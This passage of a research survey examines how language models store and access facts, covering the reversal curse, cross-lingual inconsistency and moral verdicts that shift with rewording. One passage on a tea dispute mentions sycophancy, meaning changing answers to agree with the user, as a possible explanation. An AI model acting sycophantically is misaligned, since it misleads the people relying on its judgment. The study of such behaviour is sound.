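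Whether a model retrieves a stored fact can depend on the direction of the question. Among the facts it encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. It therefore passed only the direct pair for about 18%, only the reverse pair for about 9%, and neither pair for about 8%. For most of the encoded facts on which GPT-5 failed at least one question, it still passed both questions in one direction.

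Rare facts were also harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. A fact's popularity is the same whichever question is asked, so it can't explain why a model answers one question about Oasis and misses another. The gap in recall suggests that a model can store a rare fact and still need a lot of surrounding text to recall it.

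In 104 comparisons between the article's wording and everyday wording, Calderon and colleagues found that rewording had no significant effect on overall success rates. But a model can succeed equally often with both wordings while failing on different facts.

### The reversal curse

Researchers first interpreted models' difficulty with reverse questions as a failure to learn. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when the question contained the description, but produced the description only 0.1% of the time when the question contained the name. For statements that put the name first, the model, when given the description, assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

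The same team found a milder version with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. Models could draw the reverse inference when the original statement was in the context window. Berglund and colleagues tentatively suggest that training on "A is B" changes what the network computes when it processes A, but not when it processes B.

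WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions complicate this account. In this format, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, arguing that a model that had never learned the reverse association would do poorly in any format.

An access table for the Oasis example would then look like this, for a model that shows the typical pattern.

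| Elicitation condition | Information available to the model |
|---|---|
| The article on Oasis, cut off just before the name of the venue | Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk |
| "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" | Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk |
| "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" | No relevant information about the band |
| The same question, with Oasis among four options | Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk |

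People show a similar pattern. A shorter account by Calderon and Yona (2026), also titled *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, defines recall as retrieving a stored fact without outside cues, and recognition as picking it out from alternatives. Most of us have recognized a name we couldn't recall a moment earlier, and psychologists have found that people can often predict when they will recognize something they can't recall. People also find it harder to recite a memorized sequence backward. But Berglund and colleagues knew of no human case as extreme as GPT-3's, where learning a statement in one direction gave no measurable help in the other.

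Success at multiple choice doesn't establish that the model has one stored fact about Oasis that it can retrieve in some ways but not others. The options include the name "Oasis", so the model could check that option using its direct association from Oasis to the Boardwalk, even if it has no association from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

An experiment with invented facts supports this reading. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash the facts and then trained it to think about them. Even then, the model could not reverse a fact directly. Instead, it came up with candidate names and checked them one by one. This worked better than chance but much worse than having the facts in the context window, because the checks were unreliable.

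The internal representations of small models also provide evidence against the idea that a model stores a fact and its reverse as a single entry. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that help models answer questions that reverse a learned fact. These methods worked only if training sometimes required the model to predict the first item of a fact from the second. Otherwise, accuracy on reverse questions fell to 0%. Even when the methods worked, the model's representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if it had stored two entries. However, the largest model studied had only 4 billion parameters, and the probes could have missed a nonlinear link between the two entries.

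The "one fact" in the access table is therefore a fact about Oasis, and the network may store it as one entry or two. The same uncertainty applies to facts that a model can state in only one language.

### Thinking as a means of recall

Thinking helped models trained to use it recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. For GPT-5, it also cut the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. These gains are surprising because questions such as where Oasis first played don't require reasoning in several steps.

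Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, identify two reasons why thinking before answering helps. One is that the network does more computation before it answers. With no thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 20.6% on one set of questions and 45.7% on another. When they replaced its thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy was 26.2% on the first set and 55.4% on the second.

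The other reason is that related facts help the model retrieve the answer. With thinking turned off, the model answered that the tenth king of Nepal was Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The experimenters then turned thinking off again and gave the model the facts from its list, leaving out the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. It still answered correctly, but it failed when they gave it meaningless text of similar length instead.

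In terms of the access table, the model's own writing had put it in a condition where it could retrieve the answer. People do something similar when they go through the alphabet to recall a name. However, *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models trained to reason and found that by default they do not reason in the way that best retrieves facts, though further training can improve this.

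### Questions that refer to their subject indirectly

Everyday questions often include a situation. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) compared plain questions, such as what the capital of Germany is, with short scenes. In one scene, Alex arrives in Germany and heads for the country's political capital, and the model has to say which city Alex goes to. The study tested nine open models with up to about 12 billion parameters on 1,742 facts in five languages.

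Accuracy was generally lower with the scenes in all five languages. It fell most for questions about capitals, headquarters and people's native languages, and hardly at all for continents, perhaps because there are few to choose from. Larger Llama and Gemma models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but the effect of size was less clear for the Qwen models. Replacing invented names with common real ones had no consistent effect, so unfamiliar names were probably not the cause of the drop.

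This is weaker evidence of unequal access than the reversal results. The scene still mentions Germany, and a model that fails may be able to retrieve the capital but not work out that the question requires it. The scoring may also have contributed to the failures, since an answer counted only if it began with the right name, so "Alex goes to Berlin" would have received no credit.

### Unequal access without contradiction

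Results on WikiProfile meet some of the criteria for fragmented belief. A model passes a question only if it answers correctly in most of its attempts, and the main conclusions hold when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The direction of a question predicts some of the failures. New information can also fail to spread from one condition to another, as it did when GPT-3 learned about Uriah Hawthorne. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in model editing, where researchers alter a model's weights to change a single fact. The edit can change the answer to the direct question but not to the reverse question.

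But these results don't show a whole body of information coming into use together, as Lewis's did on the train. A reverse question about Oasis makes one fact hard to retrieve, but it doesn't make the model switch to a conflicting account of the band's history. The rows of the model's access table contain different amounts of information, but they need not contradict one another.

Someone who favors a unified account of belief could accept all of this and say that the model has one consistent set of beliefs but can't use all of them at any given moment. That is a real concession, but a much smaller one than admitting that the model believes two incompatible things.

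### Whether a wrong answer is a belief or a guess

A model that can't recall a fact often gives a wrong answer instead of answering "I don't know." Suppose it completes the Oasis article with "the Boardwalk" but names another club when asked directly. If it believes both answers, its beliefs conflict, as Lewis's did. If the second answer is a guess, the model has one belief that it sometimes fails to use.

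Repeating the question won't show whether a model is guessing. Calderon and colleagues imagine a model that gives the same wrong venue eight times out of eight, but a model that is guessing could do that too. Someone betting on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time should bet on heads every time, without believing that the next toss will be heads. Training that rewards correct answers could likewise teach a model to give its best guess every time.

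It is more informative to check whether the model relies on the answer elsewhere and keeps it when nothing relevant has changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash first answered a question about Nepal's kings with Jitari Malla, but when the experimenters added meaningless text to the prompt, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah. Both answers were wrong. The added text had no bearing on the question, so the first answer looks like a guess, though this is only one question.

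WikiProfile could test more widely whether models believe their wrong answers or are guessing by including each model's own wrong answer among the multiple-choice options. The wrong options currently come from the pipeline that wrote the questions. A model that switched to the right answer when it was listed was probably guessing before, while one that chose its own wrong answer again would seem more likely to believe it.

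A guess can also act like a belief once the model has written it down. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash stated in its thinking. On one set of questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all of those facts were true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Part of this gap comes from hard questions, but a smaller gap remained when they compared attempts at the same question. The false statement may have caused the wrong answer, or both errors may have come from the same failure of recall. In the first case, a guess guided what that instance said next, as a belief would.

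## How training creates separate copies of the same knowledge

Oasis's first gig may appear in a biography of the band on one website, in a quiz on another, and in Korean on a third. A person who reads all three will usually notice that they describe the same event. A language model learns from such texts by adjusting its weights to better predict each next token. It can predict well with separate sets of weights for biographies and quizzes, and the training objective doesn't directly reward it for storing the fact only once.

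Merging the copies would help indirectly, by freeing up space in the weights and letting what the model learned from biographies improve its predictions on quizzes. But training moves in small steps, and it may settle on a solution with two copies without finding the one with a single copy. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, call this failure compartmentalization, in which a model treats several presentations of the same content as partly or completely distinct and learns the content again for each.

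### English text in several codes

To measure the harm from compartmentalization, Howe and Wingate needed different presentations of exactly the same content, so they made copies of the vocabulary. Their tokenizer gives each token a number *t* below *V* = 16,384. In copy *j* of the vocabulary, the same token gets the number *jV* + *t*. The word "apple" has a different number in every copy, and the network starts with no information that these numbers represent the same word. They split 131 billion tokens of web text evenly among up to eight copies of the vocabulary and trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

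A model that recognized the codes as equivalent would learn about as fast with eight as with one. A model that learned each code from scratch could need up to eight times as much training, because each code makes up only an eighth of the data. In one comparison, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many steps to predict equally well with eight codes as with one. At every model size, final predictions also got worse as the number of codes grew, which suggests that the copies were competing for capacity. When the second code contained random tokens instead of language, the model learned English as efficiently as it would have from English alone, so the loss of efficiency came from learning the structure of a second text.

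The networks could have used a single shared copy, but ordinary training from a random start did not produce one. When Howe and Wingate gave "apple" the same initial representation in every code, the models learned as efficiently as with one code, even though training could have made the representations diverge. They also took a model trained on one code, duplicated its word representations, and trained it briefly on several codes. It then predicted all of them as well as it had predicted the first.

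The experimenters added translations to the training data, which were passages that appeared first in one code and then in another. The models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly, but in most conditions the translations did not improve their predictions within each code. At about 1 billion parameters and with eight codes, translations helped when they made up at least half of the training data, but not when they made up a quarter. With two codes, they made the predictions slightly worse. A model can therefore translate between two codes without using what it has learned in one to predict text in the other.

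Rewarding the network directly for representing the same passage similarly in different codes removed about 83% of the disadvantage with six or eight codes, but had no measurable benefit with two. Howe and Wingate have no definite explanation for why the representations merged more easily with more codes.

They also tried a case closer to the Oasis example. They invented 15,000 people and wrote each person's details both as a biography and as questions and answers, then trained models with 35 million parameters.

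| Training text | Facts recalled when continuing a biography |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Biographies and questions, each in its own code | 51.5% |
| Biographies and questions in the same ordinary vocabulary | 18.8% |

Models trained on questions answered nearly all of them correctly. The questions added no new facts, but training on them made the model lose much of what it could recall in a biography. The loss was greater when the two formats shared vocabulary, so they must have interfered with each other instead of sharing knowledge. WikiProfile found the opposite imbalance in large models, which could often complete an article but not answer the corresponding question. The only conclusion both results support is that practice in one format need not carry over to another.

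These models are tiny by current standards, and most of the results come from a single training run. Cloned vocabularies are also a worst case, since real languages share names, numbers and often an alphabet. When Howe and Wingate trained models on English and Chinese Wikipedia, a shared vocabulary worked only a little better than two separate ones. But the largest of these models had 620 million parameters, none had trained for long, and Howe and Wingate make no claim about larger models. They cite a 2025 test by Omer Goldman and colleagues of facts that Wikipedia contains in only one language. Frontier models that weren't using thinking consistently failed to recall those facts in other languages.

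### How far answers differ between languages

*PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) turned 58,807 facts into multiple-choice questions in twelve languages and tested two 7-billion-parameter models on facts held back from training. Qwen 2.5, which learned from text in many languages, chose the correct answer from four options 54.2% of the time in nine widely used languages and 42.3% of the time in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. It answered only 5.3% of the facts correctly in all twelve languages. OLMo 2, which learned mostly from English, did so for 1.7%.

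Requiring correct answers in all twelve languages makes a low figure likely. But if Qwen's success in one language had been unrelated to its success in the others, it would have answered only about 0.03% of the facts correctly in all twelve. It did better than that, so its correct answers are correlated across languages, either because it uses shared information or because some questions are easy in every language.

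A model may also judge true statements equally well in two languages but judge false ones much better in one than in the other. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made false versions by replacing the subject or object of each fact. Five models then judged the true and false statements in eight languages. The table shows some results for false statements in which the subject was replaced with a plausible alternative.

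| Model and language | True statements accepted | False statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, German | 85.4% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 88.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, Korean | 21.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Korean | 67.2% | 84.8% |

Llama 3.1 does slightly better in Korean than in German on true statements. On false statements, it does 26 points worse in Korean when one half of the fact is swapped, and 28 points worse when the other half is. Gemini 2.5 Flash has no such gap, but it wrote the statements, which may have given it an advantage. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean, but Mistral Nemo shows a similar drop even though, according to Park and colleagues, it does.

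Both of these tests score answers as right or wrong. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, instead compared how often each answer came up. He asked four models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick, open-ended questions in six languages, sampling ten answers at each of two temperatures. He then translated the answers into English and computed the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions *P* and *Q* for each pair of languages:

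JSD(*P*, *Q*) = √(½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

The distance is 0 if the model gives each answer as often in one language as in the other, and 1 if the answers never overlap. The average ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. It was lowest for capitals, at 0.13, and highest for people's occupations, at 0.41.

With only ten samples, however, sampling noise could produce much of the smaller distances. A model that chooses between two answers at random could easily give the first answer six times out of ten in one batch and four times out of ten in the next, and the distance between those batches is 0.17. Noise is a less likely explanation for the contrast between capitals and occupations, which appeared at both temperatures.

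### Missing knowledge and contradictory answers

The contrast between capitals and occupations need not mean that the model contradicts itself, because Manev deliberately chose questions that can have several right answers. The chess champion Boris Spassky was a citizen of both France and Russia, so a model that names one country in Spanish and the other in English has given two correct answers.

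Llama's answers in Korean are a different case, because it barely told true statements from false ones. It accepted 88% of the true statements and about 71% of the false ones. Qwen3-14B rejected most Korean statements, true or false. When Lewis was on the train, he had a definite view about which way the railroad ran, whereas in Korean these two models look more like someone who knows little about the subject and habitually says yes, in Llama's case, or no, in Qwen's.

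Common measures of consistency don't distinguish between failing to produce an answer and giving a conflicting one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, count a fact as consistent between two languages only if the model answers correctly in both. A model that knows a capital in English but produces nonsense in Greek gets the same score as one that confidently names a different city. Across 12 models and 17 languages, they found that consistency was closely related to whether the model could translate the names involved. Adding the subject's English name to the question improved both accuracy and consistency. Some failures therefore occur before the model tries to recall the fact, because it hasn't connected the foreign name with the one it knows.

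Other failures happen in the later layers. Von Rad and colleagues traced how highly OLMo ranked possible answers from one layer to the next. For one question in Spanish, the English word "London" ranked high in the later layers, but the Spanish "Londres" did not. The model had apparently found the right city but failed to name it in Spanish. If so, it had one piece of information that it failed to express in Spanish, rather than separate beliefs in the two languages.

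Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, tried to measure how much of the fact-checking gap between English and other languages comes from models failing to use information they have. They gave eight models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, 1,500 true and false claims in eight languages. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models averaged 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. A probe trained to detect truth from the models' activations scored higher than the models' own verdicts in every language, though it also did somewhat worse outside English. From this comparison, they attributed 0.026 of the gap to weaker information inside the model and 0.021 to poorer use of it.

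The gap between the model's verdicts and the probe was largest for Arabic in Llama 3B, where the verdicts scored 0.523 and the probe scored 0.871. When the researchers shifted and rotated the model's Arabic activations to line up with its English ones, the verdicts rose to 0.841. Shifting and rotating keep all distances the same, so they can't add information about which claims are true, and most of what the model needed must already have been in the Arabic activations. The gap was much smaller in large models, at 0.014 for Llama 70B and 0.006 for Qwen 32B.

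Models do give clearly conflicting answers in different languages when the conflicting information is in the prompt. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two versions of a Wikipedia article, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They asked about events after each model's training data ended and dropped any question the model could answer without the articles. When only one article contained the answer, larger models such as GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 found it whichever language the question was in. When the articles disagreed, all the models tended to follow the one in the language of the question. In a version of the test where the English article was accurate, GPT-5.5 gave that article's answer 76.5% of the time when asked in English and 20.4% when asked in the other language.

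This is closer to Lewis's two maps. The context window contains the same text both times, and the language of the question predicts which of two incompatible accounts the model uses in its answer. But the model had no opinion of its own about these events, and it might reasonably interpret a question in Korean as a request for what the Korean article reports. It would help to ask the model whether the articles disagree. If it answers that they do and explains its choice, it has combined the two accounts, even though it repeated only one of them.

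The evidence for conflicts in what models learned during training is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues found that when models judged a claim correctly in English, they misjudged it in another language 15.7% of the time on average. The two verdicts contradict each other, but the wrong one may be a guess. To find real conflicts, researchers would have to rule out guessing in each language, using questions with only one right answer. Disagreement between languages on moral questions is even harder to interpret because the right answer may be unclear.

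### A training text with many authors

The training text discussed so far repeats the same information in different forms, but much training text also contains disagreements. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagines an encyclopedia whose articles each have a single author. A third of the authors believe a set of claims A, a third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both, including any contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each a list of ten claims, and trained a small network to predict them. The articles did not identify their authors.

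Of the articles the trained network wrote, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed both. Its output as a whole was full of contradictions, but most individual articles were not. A simple classifier could predict which kind of author the network was imitating with 98% accuracy, using the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for A articles, it wrote as an A author 89% of the time.

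The network had learned that the claims so far are evidence about which claims come next. The preceding text predicts which body of claims guides the output, and those claims are consistent with each other, much as we would expect if the network had fragmented beliefs. Andreas doesn't accept that description. He argues that we should not expect a model trained on conflicting authors to have any beliefs of its own, and that beliefs exist only for the authors it represents in a given context. On his view, the model is more like the shared email account than like Lewis.

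Contradictions can arise even when every author is consistent. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (Betz and Richardson, 2022) applies an idea from voting theory called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three authors each give a consistent ranking of three tennis players by height.

| Author's ranking, tallest first | Ana is taller than Bea | Bea is taller than Cleo | Cleo is taller than Ana |
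|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Bea, Cleo | True | True | False |
| Bea, Cleo, Ana | False | True | True |
| Cleo, Ana, Bea | True | False | True |
| Majority | True | True | True |

The majority's three sentences about height cannot all be true. A model that learned each sentence separately, and agreed with most authors on each, would accept all three. Betz and Richardson mention that a real model, XLM-RoBERTa, judged Warsaw to be north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw.

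To test the idea, Betz and Richardson simulated 120 groups of 5 to 25 authors, gave each author a consistent ranking of some of 200 items, and trained a separate model on each group's writings. Where most authors had a view, the model's confidence in a sentence closely matched the share of authors who believed it. Some models were inconsistent on as many as one in five of the triples tested. Models trained on groups with more inconsistent majority views tended to be more inconsistent, but the correlation of 0.54 leaves around 70% of the variation between models unexplained. The simulated authors wrote in a tiny artificial language, and Betz and Richardson leave open how far the dilemma explains contradictions in models trained on real text.

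The example also depends on treating belief as yes or no. Two of the three authors support each of the three sentences. A model that gave each sentence a probability of 2/3 would be coherent, because at most two of the sentences can be true and the three probabilities add up to 2. Betz and Richardson count these probabilities as a violation because they use a stricter rule from fuzzy logic. A model with these probabilities would contradict itself only when it had to answer yes or no and picked the more likely answer each time.

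These two accounts predict different effects of context. Andreas's network infers which author it is imitating, so it should contradict itself mostly across different texts. Betz and Richardson asked about each sentence on its own, so their model had no author to imitate. If a few sentences by the first author came before the questions about Ana, Bea and Cleo, a model like Andreas's should adopt that author's ranking and stop contradicting itself. A model that had only absorbed the majority view of each sentence would still accept all three.

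### What reduces the divergence, and what it costs

Von Rad and colleagues compared several ways of making a model's answers consistent across languages. In their own method, the model makes eight attempts at each question, answering in all twelve languages each time. Each attempt earns a point for every right answer, loses half a point for every answer that isn't among the options, and gets an extra point if all twelve are right. Training then favors the higher-scoring attempts. The table shows the changes for Qwen, in percentage points. "Free recall" means answering without options, and the last column shows results on a broader knowledge test in the less widely used languages.

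| Training method | Right in all 12 languages | Free recall, training languages | Free recall, new languages | Broader knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers in all languages | +2.4 | +9.4 | +8.2 | −2.1 |
| Matching answer probabilities across languages | +6.5 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Matching the model's English answers | +1.6 | +5.6 | +3.2 | −3.2 |
| Ordinary training on the right answers | +3.4 | +2.8 | +4.1 | −2.9 |
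| More pretraining on translated texts | −1.4 | −8.8 | −12.0 | −3.1 |

The method that most improved agreement on multiple-choice questions barely improved free recall. The reward method improved free recall even in languages not used in the training, which supports von Rad and colleagues' view that the main problem is unreliable access to knowledge rather than missing knowledge. Translated texts did harm. This resembles the result with cloned vocabularies, where learning to translate seldom led to shared knowledge. Translated texts were less harmful to OLMo's multiple-choice answers, but they damaged its free recall too.

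A model's answers may agree more across languages even if its separate copies of the same knowledge haven't merged. After training with the reward method, OLMo had 38% more neurons that responded mainly to English, and fewer for most other languages. The model may have learned to route more of its answers through English, but the researchers didn't test whether those neurons caused the improvement.

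Manev found that changing the prompt could reproduce much of the effect of changing the language. He asked Gemma questions in English but told it to adopt the perspective of a typical person living in Bulgaria, Germany or Spain. Its answers usually moved toward those it gave in that country's language. He concludes that answers differ between languages at least partly because the model selects different stored information. But the instruction may also have led the model to play a role, or given it relevant information. It raised the share of local answers to questions about everyday customs from 33% to 86%, but the correct answer to some of these questions, such as the right time for dinner, depends on the country. Adding a fixed vector to the model's activations had a similar effect on the target questions, but it could make answers to other questions worse. In one test, by Manev's count,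 the Bulgarian vector worsened the answers on 182 ordinary subjects and improved them on only 36.

Betz and Richardson had language models write out what followed from the models' own beliefs, then trained them on those texts. In one set of groups, this reduced inconsistent triples from about 15% to under 4%. Their follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), reports that the same kind of training also gradually made models' degrees of belief coherent.

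None of these methods guarantees that a model's consistent answers will be correct. Matching OLMo's answer probabilities across languages raised the share of facts the model got right in all twelve from 1.7% to 6.4%, but also raised the share it got consistently wrong from 1.5% to 4.1%.

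## Moral questions whose answers depend on how they are put

On the Reddit forum *Am I the Asshole?*, people describe a quarrel they had and strangers decide who was in the wrong. One person wrote about an old gaming chair an ex had given them. The table shows parts of the post before and after a rewrite in the third person.

| Original post | Third-person version |
|---|---|
| "I dated my ex" | "The main person dated their partner" |
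| "he gave me his old gaming chair cuz I needed one" | "their partner gave the main person an old gaming chair" |
| "after we broke up he said keep the chair" | "the partner told the main person to keep the chair" |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) that at least three out of four language models changed their verdict after the rewrite. A model that names two different clubs as the site of Oasis's first gig has made at least one mistake. Changing its verdict about the chair is less clearly a mistake, because the right verdict is open to dispute and the rewrite may have changed something relevant to it.

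### Verdicts on 2,939 quarrels

The posts came from the first three months of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took no part in the judging, wrote eleven altered versions of each. Two reviewers checked 100 altered versions and found that all of them preserved the central conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all released in 2024 or 2025, then gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered posts. They could blame the poster, the other person, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three attempts at the original post.

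Some versions contained only small edits, such as a remark about warm weather. Others added a persuasive sentence, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The point-of-view versions either retold the story in the third person or kept the first person and removed the forum's vocabulary.

| Model | Disagreement with itself on the original | Flips after small edits | Flips after persuasive sentences | Flips after a new point of view |
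|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of small edits is largely within the noise floor. But they measure noise as the share of posts on which a model's three verdicts were not unanimous, and a single new verdict departs from the majority less often than that. If a model wavers between two verdicts, the rate is between a third and two-thirds of their figure. Compared with this lower noise level, small edits probably had a slight effect on every model except DeepSeek. The effect of changing the point of view is well above the noise by either measure.

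Flips were most common in close cases. Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped most often, and verdicts against the other person least often. A model was also more likely to flip on a post if its verdicts on the original had already varied. Even so, 58% of the flips changed the verdict on whether the poster was to blame at all.

### What a new point of view changes

Changing the narrator of a story can change the evidence a reader has. Someone who posts about their own quarrel has a reason to leave out their worst moments, and a sensible reader allows for that. A third-person account reads like a neutral report, so the same claims may deserve more trust. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that their rewrites can subtly alter how responsible or how deliberate a person seems. Their rewrite of the lines about the chair changed "ex" to "partner" and dropped the word "he".

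With the new versions, models blamed the poster alone less often, but they also blamed the other person alone less often, and they more often blamed everyone or no one. This doesn't fit the explanation that models flipped because they trusted the narrator more. The new versions still tell the poster's side, so greater trust should mostly have helped the poster.

Half of the point-of-view versions kept the same narrator. In one, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" These versions flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person versions. Much of the effect therefore doesn't depend on who tells the story.

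The forum's vocabulary might prompt a model to judge as the forum's members do. But the two questions also differ in meaning. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault without being an asshole, so a model that says so hasn't contradicted itself. Each format also had its own instructions for judging, which may have added to the difference in answers. Researchers could test this by giving the same definition of fault with both versions.

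The persuasive sentences did add evidence, but not always with the expected effect. In one post, the narrator had asked his girlfriend whether she was sure she wanted tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one, but all three switched to blaming him when the closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Sycophancy, which means changing an answer to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect. The models may have treated his confidence as a sign that he hadn't listened to her.

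### The same story in a different task format

Changing the task leaves the story alone. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva normally asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. For a sample of 1,200 original and altered posts, they also tried three other formats:

- The model explained its view before giving a verdict.
- The same instructions appeared in the system message, the part of the prompt where developers normally describe how a model should behave.
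- The model saw only the post, with no instructions, and a classifier assigned a verdict to whatever advice it gave.

Only 35.7% of cases received the same verdict in all three. This figure overstates how unstable the models' judgments are. Two people who labeled a sample of the free-form advice agreed on the verdict only 66.1% of the time, so some of the apparent changes in verdict must be labeling errors. The sample also contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so it underrepresented the most stable kind, blaming the other person, which made up more than half of all verdicts on the original posts. When models judged unaltered posts in only the three formats that required a verdict, about 65% of verdicts stayed the same across those formats.

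Moving the instructions to the system message, which provides no evidence about who behaved badly, still had a large effect on one model. GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts, although it had given inconsistent verdicts on only 3.9% of the original posts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 11%. These figures come from only 100 posts, chosen to include more hard cases than usual, but that can hardly explain the tenfold difference in GPT-4.1.

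Without instructions, the models became much more lenient. The share of verdicts that blamed the poster alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of the replies contained no verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that the task's structure brings out a "moral judge" persona that is not the models' stable default. Tact would produce the same pattern, since a friend who thinks you behaved badly may comfort you and not say so until you ask. Asking the model for a verdict in the same conversation, after it has given its advice, would help to tell whether it had changed its opinion or only withheld it.

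### Thinking and newer models

Four models that think before they answer still flipped 19.4% of their verdicts when Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested them on the same 1,200 posts. The researchers searched the thinking of three of these models for places where the model rechecked its conclusion. When a model rechecked in every format, its verdicts agreed across formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked. Rechecking probably didn't cause the disagreement, since hard dilemmas would lead to both.

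*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking on and off (or, for one model, set to a minimum). Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode. Turning thinking on changed the majority verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, but much of this change could be noise, because a model's three verdicts within a single mode differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Average thinking per answer ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Claude's verdicts changed least, but it did hardly any thinking that could have changed them.

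On the 21 scenarios that divided the models, thinking brought them somewhat closer together, raising the average number of pairs of models that agreed from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. However, a more direct statistical estimate of the increase was compatible with zero.

The models also gave the same verdict on 90% to 100% of paraphrased scenarios. This result rests on only ten pairs of scenarios, and a score of nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%. The fair comparison with the older models is their results after small edits, when they kept about 92% of their verdicts. Madur's paraphrases don't show how newer models respond to a new narrator or a different task format.

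### Moral judgment in six languages

A model asked a moral question in a particular language might answer with the moral outlook of that language's speakers. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One set of dilemmas came with human judgments collected separately in each language. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with those judgments, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi.

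These scores don't show how often a model contradicts itself. A model that gave the same verdicts in English and Hindi would still score differently wherever the people who supplied the judgments disagreed. Dilemmas translated from English are more informative because each has the same reference judgment in every language. The models again did best in English, so some of their verdicts must have changed with the language.

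Weak comprehension could explain much of this, as it could explain Llama's tendency to accept false statements in Korean. Farid and colleagues also found little sign of separate moral outlooks. The explanations that Qwen3.5-27B, one of the stronger models, gave for its verdicts mostly concerned consequences in five of the six languages, while in Hindi they more often concerned duties. Across the models, the values associated with verdicts in a language only sporadically matched those of its speakers. On dilemmas with Chinese reference judgments, the models agreed with the Chinese annotators slightly more often in Russian than in Chinese.

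### Whether moral answers have to agree

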